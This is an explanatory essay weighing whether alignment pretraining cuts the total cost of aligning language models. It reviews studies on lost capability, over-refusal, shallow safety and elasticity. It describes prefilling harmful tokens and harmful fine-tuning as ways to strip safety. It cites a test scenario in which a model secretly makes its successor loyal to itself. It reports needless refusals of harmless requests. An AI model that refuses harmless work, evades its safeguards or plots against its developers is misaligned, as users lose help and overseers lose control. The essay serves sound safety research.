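# Whether alignment pretraining lowers the total cost of aligning a language model

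## Alignment pretraining, the alignment tax and how to count it

Alignment pretraining is the practice of adding, rewriting or labelling some of a language model's pretraining text so that the model already tends towards the wanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. They have mostly left alignment, the work of getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, to the fine-tuning phase. Safety pretraining is the form of alignment pretraining that targets harmful requests and harmful content.

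Making a model behave well takes compute and labour, and sometimes makes the model less capable or less willing to help. Researchers call this the alignment tax. One argument for alignment pretraining is that a model that starts out well disposed should need less correction later, which would lower the total tax. But alignment pretraining also takes compute and labour, and the argument doesn't show whether it saves more than it adds. Most of the direct measurements come from models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger.

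### The training stages

Most developers keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Their pipeline is a convenient guide to the stages of training.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the data. The Olmo 3 models learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar text. Developers can work on alignment at this stage by removing, rewriting or labelling harmful documents, or by adding newly written ones that support alignment. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used all of these methods to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and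 had another model rewrite risky passages in an educational frame. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then made short moral lessons from those dialogues. They also inserted a harm-warning token throughout text that scored as unsafe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change the model's picture of how AI systems behave. They generated news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option, and added enough of them to make up about 1% of the tokens.

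Midtraining is a shorter stage than pretraining and uses better data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Developers can wait until this stage to add alignment documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained base model on documents about the wanted facts, rules or motivations, written like ordinary pretraining text rather than as chats between a user and an assistant. Tice and colleagues tried several timings for their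 synthetic documents, including adding them only from midtraining and adding them in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end.

These stages produce the base model. The comparison is a standard base model, whose developers made no alignment interventions during these stages. The boundary with post-training is slightly blurred. For example, Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into their midtraining mix to prepare for post-training. A developer who adds refusal dialogues at that stage has moved part of safety fine-tuning earlier, and a fair count has to include its cost.

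Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example conversations, and the alignment data consists of examples in which the assistant handles a harmful request well. Tice and colleagues used Olmo 3's mixture of 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of which concern safety. In preference optimisation, the model sees two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes it towards the better one. Of their 270,000 pairs, 26,000 concerned safety. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. A program can score arithmetic, but harmlessness is harder to score. For such judgements of quality, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a reward model, a second network that they trained on human rankings of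 answers. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches safe behaviour.

After a model is released, a company with a copy may fine-tune it on its own data. This data usually includes no alignment material, and fine-tuning can make the model less safe even when the data is harmless. Maini and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then posing the harmful requests again. Restoring the lost safety requires another round of safety training.

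### Where the alignment tax comes from

According to Wiktionary, the first attested use of *alignment tax* is in an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea reached language-model experiments in 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared models with and without a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but made models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues added that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more. Because the effect on coding changed sign with model size, figures from small models may not hold for large ones.

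When Ouyang and colleagues later fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, its scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They called this drop an alignment tax and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

In both cases the tax was lost performance. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, defined the tax more widely in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He added development taxes (researcher time, compute, pay for human labellers) and the delay before a product can ship, which was about nine months for the first GPT-3 pipeline. He also counted refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance, and noted that the tax can be negative, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*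 is about as broad, counting developer time, extra compute or decreased performance relative to an unaligned alternative. Here, the alignment tax is everything that developers and users give up to have an aligned model. The total alignment tax is the sum of this over every training stage, compared at the same level of safety.

A narrower definition is easier to compute, and misleading here. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as

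$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on general benchmarks, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. This works well when all the methods under comparison start from one and the same model, as theirs do. Alignment pretraining changes the starting model. A base model that lost five points during pretraining and one point afterwards would show a tax of one.

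The remedy is a common reference point. Let $C(b,d)$ be the capability score of a finished model that began as base model $b$ and received an amount $d$ of safety fine-tuning, with all other post-training held fixed. Let "std" be the standard base. Then the whole capability loss of any pipeline splits into two parts that add up exactly:

$$C(\text{std},0)-C(b,d)=\underbrace{C(\text{std},0)-C(b,0)}_{\text{lost through the base model}}+\underbrace{C(b,0)-C(b,d)}_{\text{lost in safety fine-tuning}}$$

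Sun and colleagues' formula corresponds to the right-hand part. The left-hand part is zero for a standard base model, so people who work only on fine-tuning can ignore it.

### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, so lower is safer. The requests come from public collections such as HarmBench and AdvBench. Because a base model continues text and does not yet answer questions, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as openings for the model to complete. The ASR of a base model and the ASR of a finished assistant therefore come from different tests, and subtracting one from the other means little. Comparing two base models, or two finished assistants, is sound.

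The misalignment rate measures a different kind of failure, which is how often a model chooses a misaligned action over an aligned one. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one action of each kind. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Random answers would score 50%. To limit the effect of wording, they averaged the results over eight prompt formats, with the two options in both orders. They acknowledge that the test measures which of two actions a model leans towards, not whether it could carry out the plan.

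A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Its refusal to explain how to make a weapon is little evidence about whether it would accept being shut down. So "equal safety" has to mean equal on a stated measure, and a developer who cares about both measures would have to match both.

Capability benchmarks are standard tests of what a model can do. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Researchers often report a plain average over several benchmarks. That average depends on which benchmarks they choose, and steady results elsewhere can mask a drop in mathematics. Maini and colleagues used nine benchmarks and Tice and colleagues used seven, and the two lists only partly overlap, so a one-point loss in one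 study is not equivalent to a one-point loss in the other.

Needless refusal, which the literature mostly calls over-refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request, typically one that merely sounds dangerous. Maini and colleagues drew 300 such requests from PHTest and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort each answer into one of four classes: compliant and helpful, compliant and unhelpful, partial refusal, or full refusal. They count partial and full refusals as over-refusal. This leaves out compliant but unhelpful answers, which matters for very small models. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 300 gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models could be chance.

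### Three claims and six entries

The case for a lower total tax consists of three separate claims about a model that starts from a safety-pretrained base: it needs less safety fine-tuning to reach a given level of safety, it refuses fewer harmless requests at that level, and it keeps more of its capability after post-training. Any of these could hold without the others. For instance, a safety-pretrained model might need half as many safety examples but still refuse too many harmless requests if its pretraining data had taught it to avoid whole topics.

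Against these possible savings stand the costs of the early work. Together they make six entries.

| Entry | What it contains | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining data and compute | Scoring, rewriting and generating documents, and any added training on them | Chip-hours, money |
| Capability change in the base model | Gap to the standard base | Benchmark points |
| Safety fine-tuning effort | Examples, human labels, compute, weeks of trial runs | Examples, hours, money |
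| Capability lost in post-training | Drop that safety fine-tuning causes | Benchmark points |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that the finished model turns down | Share of harmless requests |
| Repair after later fine-tuning | Renewed safety training after benign fine-tuning | Examples and compute, each time |

Only the two capability entries share a unit, so only they can be added. At equal safety, one pipeline is clearly better than another if it is no worse on every entry and better on at least one. Unless the developer also releases the base model, this comparison should use the sum of the two capability entries, because users only get the finished model. The rule is safe but weak, because it doesn't settle cases where each pipeline is better on some entries. The choice then depends on the weight given to each entry, which differs between a company with a hundred million users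 and a university laboratory.

Leike's post offers a partial way to express lost capability as the cost of extra compute. Suppose an aligned model scores lower than before but regains its old score by writing two answers and keeping the better one. It then uses 100% more compute on every request, so the tax is 100%. If it instead needs four answers on a tenth of the tasks and one on the rest, the extra compute comes to 30%. The post gives 40% because it counts the answer that the model would have written anyway. The method fails where extra attempts do not help, such as on a request that the model refuses every time.

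The weight given to each item also depends on whether it recurs. A developer pays for synthetic documents once, but users meet needless refusals for as long as the model is in service, and the model needs repair after each round of outside fine-tuning. The more people use a model, the more these recurring burdens matter relative to the one-time expense of pretraining. Some safety methods also use extra compute on every answer. SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues built for SafeLM, looks one token ahead for each candidate continuation and drops those likely to lead to the harm-warning token. The extra compute SafeBeam uses should be counted in the cost of any result that depends on it.

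### An invented example

These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. A model with ordinary post-training and no safety work scores 60 on a capability index. Two teams each produce a finished model with an attack success rate of 5%, one starting from a standard base model and the other from a safety-pretrained one. The four entries that do not concern capability are equal for both teams.

| Invented figures | Standard base | Safety-pretrained base |
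|---|---|---|
| ASR of the finished model | 5% | 5% |
| Points lost through the base model | 0 | 1 |
| Points lost in safety fine-tuning | 3 | 1 |
| Final capability score | 57 | 58 |

The safety-pretrained pipeline loses one point early but saves two later, so it finishes one point ahead. Since everything else is equal, it is better overall.

If the early loss were three points instead of one, perhaps because the synthetic documents crowded out useful text, the safety-pretrained model would finish at 56 and the standard one still at 57, so the standard pipeline would be better. Fine-tuning would still lower the safety-pretrained model's score by one point and the standard model's by three. A team that measured each model only against its own base would therefore report the same two-point advantage for safety pretraining in both cases, and here it would recommend the worse model.

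Now suppose the early loss is one point again, but preparing the documents takes compute equal to 2% of the pretraining budget, and safety fine-tuning takes no less compute than before. The safety-pretrained pipeline then ends up one point more capable but uses that much more compute. A developer who thinks one point is worth the extra compute should choose it, unless spending the same compute on ordinary pretraining would gain two points. Even complete measurements of both pipelines therefore don't settle which has the lower total cost, because that depends on what else the compute could have been used for.

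### The experiment that would settle it

Both teams in the example reached exactly 5%, but real teams would have to try different amounts of safety fine-tuning to find where each model crosses that line. The experiment therefore needs both kinds of base model and a range of doses, say no safety data, a tenth of the customary quantity, a third, the full quantity and three times that. Training each kind of base model with three random seeds (separate runs from different random starting points) would show how much results vary by chance. That makes six base models and thirty finished ones. The researchers would measure ASR, the misalignment rate, needless refusal and capability on all thirty, then fine-tune each on harmless data, measure ASR again, and record how much safety training it takes to return ASR to its earlier level.

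Let $A(b,d)$ be the ASR of base $b$ after dose $d$, and let $d_b$ be the smallest dose at which $A(b,d)$ falls to a chosen target. The effort claim holds if the safety-pretrained base has the smaller $d_b$. The refusal claim holds if that base has a lower rate of needless refusal when each model has received its own $d_b$, and the capability claim holds if its capability $C(b,d_b)$ is higher. It would be wise to repeat the comparison for several targets, since safety pretraining may help a model reach an ASR of 10% but not 1%.

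A fair comparison needs some controls that are easy to forget. The standard base model should be trained on as much neutral text as the other model gets in alignment documents, because otherwise a difference might only reflect more training. Baines and colleagues do this with unrelated documents totalling the same number of tokens. Both pipelines should also be tuned with equal care. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran each post-training stage several times with different settings before choosing. Finally, the fine-tuning data should address the same risks as the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues found that their pretraining documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while their later safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxicity.

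Most existing studies don't test a range of doses. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training. Maini and colleagues did nearly the same, but included a small share of examples with the harm-warning token for the models that had learned it in pretraining. This design is sensible for testing whether early alignment survives post-training, but it only measures how much safer one model is than another at a single dose $d_0$. This difference, $A(\text{std},d_0)-A(b,d_0)$, is the added safety. Saved effort is $d_{\text{std}}-d_b$, the difference in dose at a single level of safety. On a graph of ASR against dose, added safety is the vertical distance between two curves and saved effort is the horizontal distance, which can't be calculated from one point on each curve.

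The gap in ASR at $d_0$ can overstate or understate how much safety data the pretraining saves. If the standard model's ASR is still falling steeply at $d_0$, a little more safety data would close even a large gap, so the pretraining has saved very little. If both models have already reached the floor, the gap is zero, but the saving could still be large because the safety-pretrained model may have got there with a tenth of the data. Maini and colleagues saw something close to this second case straight after safety fine-tuning, when all their models had an ASR near zero, so their result is compatible with either a large saving or none.

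The capability comparison has the same problem. Under identical post-training, a safety-pretrained model keeps any capability loss from pretraining and still goes through the full course of safety fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show the benefit of reducing that fine-tuning. If the model finishes slightly behind, that shows that adding alignment pretraining to an unchanged pipeline reduces capability. It doesn't show whether the model would finish ahead with less safety fine-tuning.

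The gap in the evidence is largely due to cost. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours to train each base model, and they could afford only one seed per condition. Adding the alignment documents in midtraining is cheaper because many variants can start from one pretrained checkpoint, but seeds that differ only after that checkpoint will understate how much results vary between pretraining runs.

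Baines and colleagues used that economy to build something close to the right grid, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They midtrained models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens and crossed these amounts with different fine-tuning mixes. In their fictional task, the model picks a ship for a trading run, either by the rules of a charter or for the most profit. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the largest model, which had been midtrained on text about the charter, followed it 90% of the time. When 2% of those examples favoured profit instead, it followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet in ordinary chat the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. Asking them about their principles would have made them look equally safe, so a tax experiment has to match safety on behaviour. It would also vary the amount of safety data, whereas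 this grid varies which motive the fine-tuning favours. The grid's main outcome is the choice of ship, so estimating a pipeline's total cost would also require an attack success rate, a refusal rate and a capability score for each cell.

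## What alignment by fine-tuning alone costs

Alignment pretraining can save at most what fine-tuning costs. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured part of that cost by giving an openly released model safety training and comparing its skills before and after.

### Lost capability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from a publicly available safety dataset, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), separately and in sequence. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 64.3 to 57.3 after supervised fine-tuning and to 51.9 after both stages. Llama's fell from 67.3 to 43.3 after both. After the same two stages, the models lost only 1.4 and 2.1 points on MMLU, so a model can keep nearly all its academic knowledge and still get much worse at following instructions.

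These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would see at this stage, because the extra training used only safety data, whereas about 7% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning conversations concern safety. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to Qwen's two stages, the model's IFEval score recovered only to 56.9, and its score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests on which higher is safer, dropped from 95.5 to 73.2. Both assistants had also been through their developers' own safety training, and these figures don't include any losses from that training.

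Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose far more accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen assistant on worked reasoning. That training had raised average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples, each with a harmful question, a short fixed thought and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell to 32.5%, below its level before the reasoning training. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from twelve correct answers out of thirty to four.

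Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a gentler dataset with long reasoning before each safe answer, lowered s1.1-32B's score by only seven points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. On another reasoning model, LIMO, it lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by eight points. LIMO became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

More recent methods do better. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *SAVeR²*, using small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At 14 billion parameters, five existing methods lowered the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by 0.8 to 9.0 points. Their own reinforcement-learning method, SAVeR², raised it by half a point.

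| Starting model | Safety training | Capability, before → after | Safety, before → after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised, then DPO | IFEval 64.3 → 51.9 | StrongREJECT 44.8 → 95.5 | Sun, Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Supervised, then DPO | IFEval 67.3 → 43.3 | StrongREJECT 56.6 → 99.9 | Sun, Zhang and colleagues |
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | Mean of three tests 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | Huang and colleagues |
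| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | Mean of three tests 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 (supervised) | Mean of five tests 65.5 → 61.5 | Mean safety score 44.0 → 82.8 | Sun, Liu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | Mean of five tests 65.5 → 64.8 | Mean safety score 44.0 → 92.8 | Sun, Liu and colleagues |

Sun, Liu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. At 7 billion parameters, the average score fell only a little, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. They also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That is the only capability score in their main comparison at that size, and one of the few measurements of the tax on a very large model.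 The smaller models show no reliable trend with size. STAR-1 lowered scores by 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, lowered them by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9.

A safety run can use very little compute. Huang and colleagues needed ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for the short refusals and fifteen for SafeChain, or one to two GPU-hours. Pretraining each of Tice and colleagues' base models took roughly 10,000 times as much, so adding even a tiny percentage to pretraining would use more compute than a safety run like this. Large developers spend much more on safety fine-tuning, mostly on data, human labels and repeated trials. Sun, Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 Huawei Ascend processors and 15,000 training examples for the 671-billion-parameter model. Still, if alignment pretraining lowers the total cost of alignment,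 it is more likely to do so by reducing capability loss, needless refusals or repair work than by reducing the compute used in the final safety run.

### Needless refusal after safety fine-tuning

Needless refusal is the largest downside in these experiments. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training, 35% after training with STAR-1, 49% after R1-Act and 65% after RealSafe-R1. SafeChain lowered the rate to 2% but barely made the model safer. The model's average safety score was 51.7 before training, 59.3 after SafeChain and 94.3 after STAR-1.

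SAVeR² alone raised the rate of needless refusals to 47.7%. The researchers then added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, and rewarded the model for checking each request, judging it harmless and answering it. The rate fell to 22.3%, but the safety score also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1. Although the added prompts came from FalseReject, the model still refused 39% of the FalseReject test prompts, compared with 10% of the XSTest prompts.

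Ordinary users send few prompts like these, so the rates overstate how often a typical user is refused. The rates also come from research methods tested on a small model, and a commercial assistant could do much better or worse. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they all started from the same model. Even the method that best combined safety and helpfulness left the model refusing needlessly nearly five times as often as before safety training.

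### Why safety training damages other skills

A model holds its skills and its habits in one shared set of parameters, and safety training changes those parameters. Each training step moves them a small distance, $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the safety loss fastest. That direction is the opposite of the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on another skill, such as coding, by

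$$\Delta L_{\text{skill}}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{skill}},g_{\text{safe}}\rangle .$$

The inner product in angle brackets is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they conflict. When they conflict, the loss on the skill rises and the model gets worse at it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe the alignment tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. Qwen's second drop in IFEval, when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, fits this account.

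Allowing fewer parameters to change doesn't prevent the damage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. After both stages, Qwen scored 29.4 on IFEval with LoRA and 51.9 with ordinary training, although the LoRA model was also the safest on StrongREJECT. This suggests that the direction of the change matters at least as much as the number of parameters changed.

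The formula doesn't tell a developer in advance which skills will conflict with safety. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a partial answer for a related case, in which a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on a new task and includes safety examples with weight $\lambda$. They prove a ceiling on $G_f$, the model's shortfall on the task:

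$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum runs over prompts $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of the prompt in the safety data, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the safety data's answer, $\hat\mu(x)$, is from the task's answer, $\mu_f(x)$. The tax should therefore be small when the two sets of prompts barely overlap, or when the shared prompts have similar answers in both. In tests on Llama-2-7B, code prompts led to a smaller shortfall than general instructions, as the theorem predicts. This support is modest, because Chen and colleagues used Orca, a collection of general instructions, in place of real safety data.

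This explains needless refusal rather well, because a harmless question about killing a computer process looks like a harmful one but calls for the opposite response. It doesn't explain why the model that Huang and colleagues trained on short refusals fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, even though its safety data contained no mathematics. The theorem assumes that the task data stay in the training mix, where they preserve the skill, but Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone.

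The form of the answers probably mattered too. A fixed short thought before every refusal teaches a reasoning model to think briefly, and competition mathematics needs long reasoning. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data do less damage when they resemble the model's own output. They cite SafeChain, whose examples came from a DeepSeek model. Training another DeepSeek model on it lowered the GPQA score by only one point, though it also reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A large loss of capability is thus likely when safety training comes as a separate stage, without general data, in a style foreign to the model. A developer can change all three conditions without changing pretraining.

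### Safety in the first few tokens

One argument that alignment pretraining should lower the total cost of alignment starts from how little ordinary safety training changes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base models on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The models' next-token predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

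This shallow alignment makes a model easy to subvert. When Qi and colleagues wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for Llama-2-7B-Chat, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. When they wrote the first forty, it did so 57% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Even fine-tuning on Samsum, a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries, raised the rate to 23.4%, though the same fine-tuning barely changed a Gemma model.

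Alignment pretraining might supply the missing depth. If the base model already tends to avoid harmful continuations, a user who gets past the opening refusal still meets some resistance. That would make the model more robust, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety fine-tuning developers need to do. Another of Qi and colleagues' experiments suggests that the reduction might be very small. When they made the unaligned Llama-2-7B base model start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because ordinary pretraining had already taught it how to continue a refusal. A standard base model therefore needs only a small adjustment to refuse direct harmful requests, which leaves little fine-tuning for alignment pretraining to replace.

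The argument for alignment pretraining is stronger if a developer wants safety that survives tampering, because fine-tuning must then change more than the opening words of a response. Even then, fine-tuning may need few examples and reduce helpfulness only slightly. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them alongside ordinary instructions. When responses were prefilled with forty harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, DPO in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO when summed over the response, and that the effect persisted well past the opening.

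An ordinary model's sense of harm is not necessarily shallow either. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state there. Signs that the model recognised harm became clearer as the harmful answer went on. It had the relevant information but did not act on it, and post-training might well fix that.

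### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason for starting alignment early. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that a language model is elastic, meaning that after alignment it tends to move back towards the distribution of text it learned in pretraining.

Their proof treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. Because the model has a finite size, it captures the patterns in each dataset only to a limited depth. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller one $D_3$ (later fine-tuning), and assume that their distributions are independent and follow a Pareto law, in which a few items account for most of the total. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure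 how poorly the model compresses the first two, adjusted so that they are comparable. They then prove that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1 ,$$

with both derivatives positive. In words, a little later fine-tuning worsens the fit to both datasets, and worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly $k$ times as fast. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much data as alignment, the alignment would erode about 100,000 times as fast.

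They tested real models for both resistance and rebound. To test resistance, they saved successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained each on outputs from the others. Training towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than training towards a later one in every combination of three datasets and three Llama models, though some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). To test rebound, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Rebound also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining data. If that trend continued, the problem would be worse for frontier models, but experiments on models of at most 7 billion parameters can't establish that it does.

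The theorem treats the model as if it had compressed all the data at once, so the order of training doesn't matter. Starting alignment early therefore helps only by letting a developer use far more alignment text. At the 1% share that Tice and colleagues used, $k$ would be near 100, far below the values typical of fine-tuning. On Ji and colleagues' account, alignment on that scale should erode much more slowly than alignment from fine-tuning alone.

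Ji and colleagues don't report how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a given level of safety, so their paper can't support a claim that alignment pretraining lowers the total cost. A base model already close to the wanted behaviour would plausibly need less fine-tuning, but all their experiments used ordinary base models, so they didn't test this. They call cleaning the pretraining data effective but "not cost-effective", without giving figures. They also name the Pareto assumption as the main weakness of their theory.

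Elasticity could still affect the total tax through the cost of repair. The rebound result suggests that a developer can't avoid repair by adding more safety examples at the end. If a safety-pretrained model's alignment erodes more slowly, its developer saves on each repair, even if the first round of safety fine-tuning takes as long as before.

### How much better fine-tuning can recover

The tax on fine-tuning is itself falling, and every improvement leaves less for alignment pretraining to save. Gradient projection acts directly on the conflict between gradients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate which directions matter for general skills from a small set of ordinary examples, and remove from every safety update the part that lies along those directions:

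$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-U U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}},$$

where the columns of $U$ are the protected directions. Two directions, for helpfulness and truthfulness, worked better than one, and in the DPO experiments about 100 examples for each were enough. They had to re-estimate the directions as training went on, because an estimate from the start soon became stale. SAVeR² makes a milder correction, altering the safety gradient only when it opposes the gradient for reasoning. Removing this correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 93.1 to 90.6.

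With projection, Qwen's IFEval score after both stages was 64.0, almost its original 64.3, and its StrongREJECT score rose slightly to 97.1. Llama recovered only part of its IFEval loss, scoring 57.7 compared with 43.3 without projection and 67.3 before safety training, and its StrongREJECT score dropped from 99.9 to 94.5. Alignment pretraining could prevent only the capability loss that remains after projection, which is close to zero for Qwen and about ten points for Llama.

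Other methods change what the model trains on. On-policy distillation trains a model on answers it wrote itself, with a stronger or safer model as the guide. If Huang and colleagues are right that familiar data do less damage, distillation should reduce the tax, though their experiments do not test this. Safe completions replace a flat refusal with whatever help the model can give without causing harm. One of the rewards in SAVeR² similarly favours refusals that include constructive advice. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further options, including shorter reasoning in the safety data and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

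*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of capability as inevitable and concludes that the remedies still leave a slight loss. "Inevitable" is too strong, since SAVeR² improved the average score at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Needless refusal has been harder to reduce than capability loss. The best result at high safety was still 22%, so alignment pretraining has more room to help there.

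Better fine-tuning can also make safety last longer, but only if whoever does the later training cooperates. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that keeps a model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer close to the aligned model's. After fine-tuning on Samsum with this objective, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after standard fine-tuning, and it learned the summarising task nearly as well. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) penalises changes to the internal directions that carry refusal, and reports attack success rates comparable to those of the original aligned models. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own interface can impose such methods on its customers, but not on someone who has downloaded the model.

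## Experiments that build refusal of harmful requests into pretraining

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it without any safety objective, but they still start from what the model learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues built SafeLM on the premise that safety learned this early is harder to remove. Earlier researchers had made models less toxic by labelling pretraining text with human preference scores, but their models had only around 100 million parameters, while SafeLM has 1.7 billion. Its training ran for 600 billion tokens, according to its download page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*.

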